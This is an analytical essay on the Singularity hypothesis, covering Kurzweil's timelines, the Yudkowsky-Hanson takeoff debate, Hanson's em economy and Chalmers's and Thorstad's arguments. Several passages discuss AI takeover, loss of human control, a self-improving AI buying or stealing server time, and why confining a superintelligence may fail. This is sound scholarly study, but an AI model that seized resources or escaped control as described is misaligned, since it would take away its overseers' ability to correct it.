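Kurzweil would object to the phrase "lose relevance". He expects billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through its capillaries and extend its thinking. The artificial part of each person's intelligence would double every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the artificial part would predominate in the 2030s. He concludes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

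People who decline the nanobots would plainly lose relevance. Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligences to serve them devotedly, using a trivial part of the machines' capacity, so they would be comfortable but contribute nothing to research. In the 2001 essay he also wrote that progress would get out of our control and we would lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug.

It is harder to say whether people who merge with machines stay relevant. Suppose the biological and artificial parts of a woman's thinking are equal in 2035, and the artificial part then doubles every year. Her biological brain supplies about a thousandth of the total by 2045 and about a millionth by 2055. Removing it would not noticeably slow her research, so biological thought is no longer relevant even in her own thinking. Whether she is still relevant depends on whether the artificial part acts on her wishes. If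 it does, what happens still depends on what she wants, and she keeps control in the sense that matters here.

Kurzweil gives little reason to think that it would. He expects the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage, but he gives no mechanism that would make it do so. His account also depends on the nanobots arriving in time. On his schedule, machines reach human level on their own in 2029, before the artificial part of human intelligence predominates. If the machines arrive on schedule and the nanobots are thirty years late, people face the machines without having merged with them. He thus accepts a version of the Singularity hypothesis for biological humans but denies it for enhanced humans, and that denial depends on the nanobots.

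Hans Moravec, whose hardware forecast Vinge had cited in 1993, did not include Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines in his account. His 1988 book *Mind Children* reached a conclusion similar to Kurzweil's about machine intelligence by studying the progress of robotics. In 1999 he described the robots of the 2040s as our "evolutionary heirs", which would learn our skills and share our goals and values. Moravec's picture fits the Singularity hypothesis more easily than Kurzweil's because the robots would replace us, even if they were fond of us.

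### The choice of milestones

To show that acceleration is older than computers, Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. He expected critics to say he had picked events to suit his argument, so he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan and found the same trend.

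The lists are less independent than they look, since one is the physicist Theodore Modis's average of thirteen others. They may also share a bias toward recent events, which people remember in more detail, and adding more lists would not remove it. A list of events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago gives a straight line on these axes, because each gap is nine tenths of the earlier event's age. A scholar in 1500 with the same bias could have drawn much the same line ending in 1500.

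Modis became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his 2002 forecasts, he points out that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he saw none. The S-shaped trend he prefers puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI and other fields.

In his latest paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) lists 14 milestones from fire to AI and assumes they are equally important. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the first 13, places AI near the peak and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050. But he now dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-shaped trend had implied. Like Kurzweil's curve, his depends heavily on the choice of milestones, which he concedes is subjective.

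Kurzweil uses the milestones to support his claim that acceleration is a law of evolution. His dates depend on the data for computers and brains, which this objection does not affect.

### Whether growth levels off

Modis also argues more generally, in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), that every exponential curve describing real growth is the early part of an S-curve with a ceiling. Kurzweil had written that technology was reaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis calculates that a knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that only about one order of magnitude of growth remains after the knee. Kurzweil's formula requires about fifteen orders of magnitude between 2005 and the billionfold threshold.

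The calculation relies too heavily on the loose term "knee." An exponential curve has no knee, because the point where it seems to turn upward moves whenever someone rescales the axis. By Restrepo's figures, the economy's computing capacity has also grown a thousandfold since 2007, so it cannot have been at 13% of its ceiling then.

Kurzweil had already replied in the 2001 essay that S-curves apply to single technologies. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computing power kept growing through every change. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He accepts that there is an ultimate limit, which the book's *Epilogue* puts at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the whole universe.

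The reply shows that the end of one technology need not end the trend, but four past transitions to new technologies do not guarantee that a fifth will come on time. For the Singularity hypothesis, the level at which computing stops improving matters more than whether it stops. If it stopped at 10²⁰ calculations per second per $1,000, spending $1 trillion a year would not reach the billionfold threshold. Yet on Kurzweil's estimate, $1,000 would still buy the equivalent of 10,000 brains, more than enough to replace people if the software exists.

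### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They accept that a singularity "might one day occur" but think it will take a very long time. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they see three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.

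They think the first route is too slow because of what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. Evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. Better scanners would therefore produce more data without a matching gain in understanding.

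Kurzweil began his rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), by complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book. In the book, Kurzweil addresses the brain's complexity by arguing that the design of a brain region is simpler than that of a neuron, so an engineer can copy what the region does without copying every cell. Allen and Greaves would presumably answer that nobody knows what to leave out until they understand the whole.

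AI developers have since largely bypassed this dispute by making most of their progress with large neural networks trained on text and other data, with little help from detailed models of the brain. This approach is closest to the third route, and the complexity brake on neuroscience does not slow it. Kurzweil based his timetable on a different route, so even if human-level AI does arrive in 2029, part of his reasoning for that date will have been wrong. In 2001 he did mention neural networks that would learn to read and then work through all the world's literature, but he called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling scenario.

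Allen and Greaves's argument is about H. The complexity brake would also apply to D if they showed that each improvement in intelligence would be harder than the last for machines too. Even then, it would threaten the hypothesis only if it slowed the machines for decades.

### The dates since 2005

Unlike many AI forecasters, Kurzweil has not postponed his deadline. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both the 2029 date and the forecast of a merger. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, still attributes 2029 and 2045 to him. It also quotes a stronger version of the 2029 forecast, in which an AI can do everything any human can do. A machine could pass the Turing test without meeting that standard, since a conversation does not test whether it can run a laboratory.

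Kurzweil's description of 2045 has shifted. In 2005 he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times that of all humanity. In a later statement quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he said humans would multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The number and the year are the same, but the first prediction could come true without humans merging with machines.

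The same page reports that Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy for 147 predictions made since the 1990s. Even if the count is fair, it is evidence that he extrapolates trends well, which cannot show that a billionfold increase is the right threshold. He has also bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Winning would support his timeline, but people could still be directing research and politics 25 years later, in 2054.

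## Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008: one sudden AI project or a faster world economy

Kurzweil's smooth curve, Vinge's unforeseeable future and Good's machines that design better machines are different ideas, but people often discuss them as one. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about this and sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

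| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. | Predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart, so the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable. |
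| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and AI surges to superintelligence. |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support each other but that the strong claims, none of which the Singularity hypothesis needs, tend to contradict each other. For example, Kurzweil's formula implies that $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10⁵⁷ calculations per second in 2099. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can know this figure, because it depends on minds that nobody can predict. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the formula is wrong, because the formula assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines that think at the speed of transistors have taken over the engineering. These two claims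 also conflict with each other, since anyone who expects AI to keep improving itself up to the limits of physics is predicting what superhuman minds will do.

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their blog posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

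By Hanson's account, both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden leap

Yudkowsky distinguishes a process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't change how natural selection works. Scientists build on each other's discoveries, but with brains much like those of the first farmers. A few inventions, such as sexual reproduction and writing, did improve the process itself, and he thinks improvement sped up after each one. An AI that understood its own source code could improve the process directly, then use the better version to improve it again.

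Yudkowsky compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed c, the distance covered is x = ct, a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, dx/dt = cx and the distance grows exponentially. He expected an AI's progress to be nearly flat below some threshold of ability and explosive above it. He gave no growth rate because he thought his theory could support only qualitative predictions.

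In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the question more precise by asking what returns an AI gets on "cognitive reinvestment", that is, using its intelligence to increase its intelligence. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and describes three cases.

If k is below 1, the process fizzles. For example, if w units of thought yield only log₁₀ w units of improvement, a million units of thought yield 6 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 6 raises the yield to about 6.000003, so the AI gains almost nothing by continuing.

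If k is slightly above 1, growth continues at a moderate pace, and AI contributes to a world economy in which no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, an intelligence explosion follows. The AI might rewrite its software or buy or steal time on other people's servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time it has used up these easy gains, it may be able to design proteins and use them to make molecular machines that build faster processors.

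The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the undelayed neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. If each round of AI improvement adds 10%, ability doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes about a week if a round takes a day, and about 22 years if every round needs a new factory that takes three years to build.

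Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high k is human evolution. He argues that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. This is some evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out below human level. But evolution has not produced anything much smarter than people, so we can't tell from it whether gains get harder above that level, and the argument depends on them not getting much harder there. Yudkowsky also writes that whether an intelligence explosion went well would depend on the AI's goals.

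### Hanson's reply: tools that improve tools

Hanson asked why a small AI project should succeed where a similar plan had failed. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood the potential of computers unusually early, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

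Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He argued that the feedback was weak because Engelbart's tools sped up some of his team's work but did not change their brains.

Both explanations fit Engelbart's failure. Deciding between them requires knowing whether AI improves mostly through a few deep design changes, which one project could make alone, or through countless small ones. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had tested, whereas economists had spent decades studying which innovations speed up growth.

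### Growth modes and the next doubling time

Hanson's own forecast comes from the history of the world economy. In Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. For most of that time the estimates rest on population figures. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the data well. To join them, he used the formula

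C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and a value near zero makes the switch very gradual. His estimates were 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

He presented the idea to a wider audience in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with slightly different numbers.

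| Growth mode | Doubling time, 1998 model | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

To get the last row, Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as earlier ones. In the 2008 article, he estimates that the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives three weeks to three months, which is longer than the range he states. The shorter range seems to depend on his 1998 model, in which the change to industry is still under way and the doubling time is falling toward 6.3 years. With either range, the economy would grow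 more in a year than it now does in several decades.

The date is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next change would be overdue. If it lasted for as many doublings as the earlier growth of animal brains, the change would come around 2075. Yet *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) suggested a switch to fast growth in roughly a century and a half.

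Hanson also tested his model on data up to 1900. His preferred version predicted 22-fold economic growth in the twentieth century, but the economy actually grew 37-fold. The error came mainly from the date of the change to industry, which the model put in 2060 instead of 2020. Its new doubling time was close, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. A simpler model, which adds four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth. The test gives some reason to trust Hanson's speeds more than his dates, but it doesn't test a forecast of a wholly new mode, because industrial growth was already visible by 1900.

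That forecast rests on two transitions, which Holtz, a commenter on a later discussion of the idea, objected were too few to establish a law. The data are also weak. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled the same history thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument. During the 2008 debate, Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. His published article sounds more confident partly because of editing. He wrote on his blog that his last draft said a dramatic change "may" come, but the magazine printed "I expect".

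Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that people caused all the growth in Hanson's data, or at least all of it since foraging began, and their brains ran at about the same speed throughout. He saw no reason why a self-improving superintelligence and a series of drugs that each added five IQ points should both make the economy double every month. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over the possible next great innovations. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means his doubling time isn't specifically a forecast about AI.

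### Whether the leader gets away

In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 blog post, Hanson gives three reasons to doubt that one project would leave everyone else behind, even if growth became as fast as he expects. The economy now doubles in fewer generations than it once did, so early adopters have less time to outbreed others. People share information better, so an idea can spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. Economies also depend on each other more. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal relative to outsiders.

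A reader of the post replied that AI may be easier to keep secret than farming or factories. A program that stays on its owner's server is harder to copy than a plough, which neighbours can imitate by looking at it.

The advantage a lead gives also depends on the speed of growth. Hanson thought the leader in the race to emulate brains could hardly be much more than a year ahead. If ability doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader twice as capable as its nearest rival. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 4,096 times as capable. Hanson's own growth rate could therefore produce the inequality he considered unlikely, unless leads get shorter as growth gets faster. He allowed for this by supposing that a head start might last a fixed fraction of a doubling time. That seems reasonable if machines do the catching up, but less so if a rival has to recruit people, raise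 money or wait for a regulator.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, suggested another way for a leader to dominate. A project could emulate a few loyal experts and make millions of copies of them, all with the same aims. Hanson replied that companies would choose people to copy for their productivity, that few would be so loyal, and that even twins fight. Shulman answered that a government could take over the project and select for loyalty.

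### A world run by emulated workers

Hanson thought the best chance of building human-level machines within a century was to copy the brain without first understanding it. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, model how each part of a neuron turns inputs into outputs, and run the whole model on a computer. The result, a whole-brain emulation or "em", should behave like the person scanned. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy only thousands.

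Hanson pictures jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. So far the sea has covered a little land at a time, and machines have usually raised the value of the work left to people, as mass-produced cars raised the pay of designers. But if many jobs lie on a plateau at about the same height, a small rise floods them all. Ems (emulated human brains) would probably cause such a flood, because they would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people.

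Growth would then speed up because firms could copy trained workers instead of waiting for children to grow up. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A larger economy would also spend more on better computers. Hanson calculated that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable acceleration, and might grow a millionfold over the next two years.

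The number of ems would grow even faster than the economy, so their wages would fall to the cost of running one, perhaps the rent on a tiny body and a few watts of power, which is too little for a human to live on. Human wages could rise in any jobs for which rich people still wanted a human, but if machines could do everything, most people could no longer live on what they earned. In both cases human labour would stop earning most of the income, as in Restrepo's model, though average wages do not fall in that model.

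Hanson does not expect people to starve, because they could live on what they own. Someone with $1,000 invested in an economy that doubled every month would have over $1 million after ten months. This growth would not help people who owned nothing, so the outcome would depend on who owned assets beforehand or on whether anyone shared them.

No machine in this scenario has to be smarter than a person or redesign itself. Yudkowsky called it "more of the same but faster" and denied that it was a Singularity in Vinge's sense or Good's. Yet it easily satisfies the Singularity hypothesis, because human work could lose its economic relevance within about five years of the first acceleration, and ems would soon do most research as well. Even if ems count as people because each is a copy of someone, the world Hanson describes might consist of trillions of copies of a few docile minds, and everyone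 else would still lose their economic relevance.

Control is harder to assess. Hanson expected fast minds to push aside slow human committees and regulators, but he thought robots who traded and worked with people would be unlikely to exterminate them. Yudkowsky doubted that ems with ordinary human drives would accept this arrangement for more than a week when they were far faster and more numerous than their owners. If he was right, D would be even shorter in the control sense than in the economic sense.

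### What has happened since

Both men expected very fast change once machines could replace human minds, as AISafety.info notes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes the change Hanson expected as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The description is fair as a contrast with Yudkowsky's view, but it may mislead readers about the pace, because Hanson thought the next transition would take a few years at most.

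AI has since developed in a way that neither man predicted. They had discussed hand-coded programs and emulated brains, but today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from data. These systems arrived well before emulations, which counts against the order Hanson expected. One general method works for conversation, programming and mathematics, which supports Yudkowsky's belief that a few insights can achieve a lot. However, he had expected developers to write the intelligence by hand.

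Competition between laboratories looks more like what Hanson described. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and rivals often match a new advance within months. This is good evidence that ideas leak between projects and that no project has yet pulled far ahead of the rest. It is weaker evidence about what would happen above Yudkowsky's threshold, because he too expected little self-improvement below it.

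Heavy spending on computing power supports both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. A project that needs enormous data centres depends on investors, chip makers and power companies, so it can't easily outgrow the world economy on its own. If each improvement needs more hardware, progress also has to wait for construction, as the reaction in the reactor has to wait for delayed neutrons. But the data centres already exist, so an AI that found a much better algorithm could run it on them at once.

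*Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a forum post, concludes that the accelerating change and event horizon schools have done best and that the intelligence explosion school was mostly wrong. It relies heavily on the argument that the minimum energy ordinary computers need rules out rapid self-improvement. One commenter replied that physical limits are so far above present computers that they barely constrain the outcome. Another pointed out that the important threshold is the point where AI no longer needs human researchers. No AI is publicly known to have crossed it, so the verdict on the intelligence explosion is premature.

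According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce leaps in capability large enough for a sudden change before AI begins to improve itself. His forecast therefore no longer depends on self-improvement, and evidence that self-improvement is slow would weaken it less. But it becomes harder to explain why only one project would benefit. If other laboratories know the methods that produced the leap, they may soon repeat it.

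In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson again expects a change within a century or so that takes less than five years and leaves the economy doubling every month or faster. He concedes that the data on the foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

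## Chalmers's argument of 2010 and Thorstad's objections

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed over whether the change would take weeks or years. Two years later, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote a version of the argument that depends on neither timescale. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after that. Chalmers set out the argument as premises so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

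### The premises and their timing

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower standard than human-level AI as defined here. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Absent "defeaters", which he defines separately, he argues that:

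1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries" and "soon after" to mean "within decades". "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he treats as "within centuries", give or take an extra century. He thought "within years" was also a reasonable reading of "soon after", but chose decades to be conservative. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised if it came within thirty years. If it arrives in 2030, he will have been wrong about the date, but all his premises could still be true.

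These meanings are loose enough that his conclusion could be true and the Singularity hypothesis false. Suppose AI arrives in 2100, AI+ in 2130 and AI++ in 2160, with each step taking decades, as he allows. If people stayed relevant until 2160, D could be as long as 60 years, well over a generation. It would be shorter if AI+ was enough to displace them.

Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. In his blog post *When Is “Soon”?*, he contrasted Chalmers's timescale of centuries with Yudkowsky's sudden leap by a single AI. He also argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce vastly greater intelligence over centuries anyway. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate, they would rise 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best.

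### Defeaters

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational: people or machines may not want to build a successor, or may stop others from building one. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion almost trivially true. If machines can't design better machines, that makes a premise false rather than counting as a defeater.

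Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

The clause about defeaters limits what the argument predicts. If a treaty prevented anyone from building AI+ for 300 years, there would be no superintelligence in that time, yet Chalmers's conclusion would still be true. To turn the conclusion into a forecast, one has to estimate how likely defeaters are.

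### From AI to AI+

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. He later gave the second argument less weight, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and only beings that had such luck would be around to discuss it.

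The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible because, he notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers expects that AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one.

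The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that his premise needs only a small extension, enough to surpass the most capable human. A critic who rejects it would have to think that intelligence, or people's ability to create it, happens to peak at about the human level.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise has to get from AI+ to AI++, a much larger increase in intelligence. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can create an AI₃ that exceeds it by at least δ, and so on, the series eventually reaches AI++.

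This requires the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers that it might fail if, for example, a gain of 10% led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%. The table compares that series with one in which every gain is 10% and one in which gains shrink more slowly (10% divided by the generation number). All three start from an intelligence of 100.

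| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 124.8 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 133.0 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 155.3 | 121.4 |

With constant gains, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting value after 49 generations. If each gain is half the last, intelligence never exceeds about 121.4. In the middle series, intelligence has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double, so growth without limit is not enough for an explosion.

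McDermott pointed out that ever smaller increases can add up to a finite limit. Chalmers answered that his argument excludes this by definition, because every step must be at least δ. The answer is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines could keep taking such steps. But the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. Chalmers suggests limiting it to about 100 generations, if that is enough to reach superintelligence.

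Like Good's steps, the series includes no estimate of how long a generation takes. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

### Cleverer minds and faster minds

Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster. He takes the second idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who later abandoned its estimate. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are themselves machines, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months. The total is

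2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

A speed explosion can happen without an intelligence explosion. After five doublings in speed, which take just under four years, the machines would think 32 times as fast as at the start but be no more intelligent. An intelligence explosion can also happen without a speed explosion, if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last but still takes two years to design. If both happened together, each generation would be more intelligent than the last and take less time to design.

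*Can Intelligence Explode?* makes a similar distinction and reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. A speed explosion alone might be enough for the Singularity hypothesis. Scientists of ordinary ability who thought 32 times as fast could do 25 years of thinking in under ten months, although they would still have to wait for slow experiments.

Chalmers also uses speed as a fallback in case intelligence has an upper limit. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

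### From AI++ to human irrelevance

Chalmers's argument concludes only that AI++ will exist. To reach the Singularity hypothesis, it would also need the premise that people lose relevance soon after AI++ exists. As with Vinge's forecast, it is easier to accept that people would soon lose relevance in research than that they would soon lose control.

"Intelligence" may not be a single thing, so Chalmers restates the argument using any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Other abilities grow with that capacity only if they are correlated with it. Machines might become superhuman programmers without becoming equally good at politics or war, but he suspects that enough abilities are correlated to make an explosion important.

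Chalmers writes that what happens in a world with AI++ may also depend largely on the system's values. If it values obeying people, humans might keep control. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, he thinks people can't expect to survive in the long run. He leans towards Hume's view that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with any values. On Kant's view, by contrast, more rational machines might also be more moral.

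Chalmers considers keeping AI in a virtual world while people check whether it is safe. But people can only learn from the system by observing it, and what they observe can influence them. He concludes that confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, though the method might help with earlier systems. He also suggests making early systems averse to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before the next is built.

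Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He prefers integration, which would probably mean giving up the biological brain eventually. As with Kurzweil's merger, whether humans would stay relevant depends on whether the people who integrate still count as human.

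### Thorstad's target

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the most detailed reply. In his 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible". In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, he calls them "undersupported". He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so he disputes what happens after H, whereas Allen and Greaves dispute when H comes.

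Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis more strictly than this report does. His version requires the general intelligence of self-improving machines to grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and firmly in control of human destiny. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

The difference affects what his objections prove. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he suggests may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. But if people lost their relevance during those twenty years, D would be within a generation. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, goes further and describes the hypothesis as claiming that AI would take "years or months at the most" to far surpass people, whereas Chalmers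 allowed decades.

Thorstad first argues that extraordinary growth claims require extraordinary evidence. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson, responds by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but considers a short period of dangerous self-improvement credible. Separating the two versions is a good reply, because a claim about two decades requires less evidence than one about two days. It also concedes much of what Thorstad says about the fastest takeoffs.

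### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

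He is probably right about that, but progress also depends on the amount of research effort. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 because companies increased their effort as fast as the problems got harder. If AI can do research, the supply of researchers may grow with the supply of computers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the balance between rising effort and rising difficulty. *Rebooting the singularity* models this balance mathematically.

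In a discussion of that paper, a critic doubted that copies of an AI would count as additional researchers. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems. They would also be as talented as she is, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The critic answered that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points seem right. A few copies would probably help almost as much as new colleagues, but the millionth would help much less.

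Progress therefore slows if ideas become harder to find, but this would refute a slow version of the hypothesis only if progress almost stopped near human level. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes such a case, in which each gain in intelligence is half the last. Chalmers's best reply is that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit of possible intelligence. This makes a ceiling at human level unlikely, but it doesn't show that progress beyond that level would be easy.

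### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single slow component can limit the speed of a whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which only nine tenths of the work can speed up. However fast that part becomes, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building those thousands of times faster.

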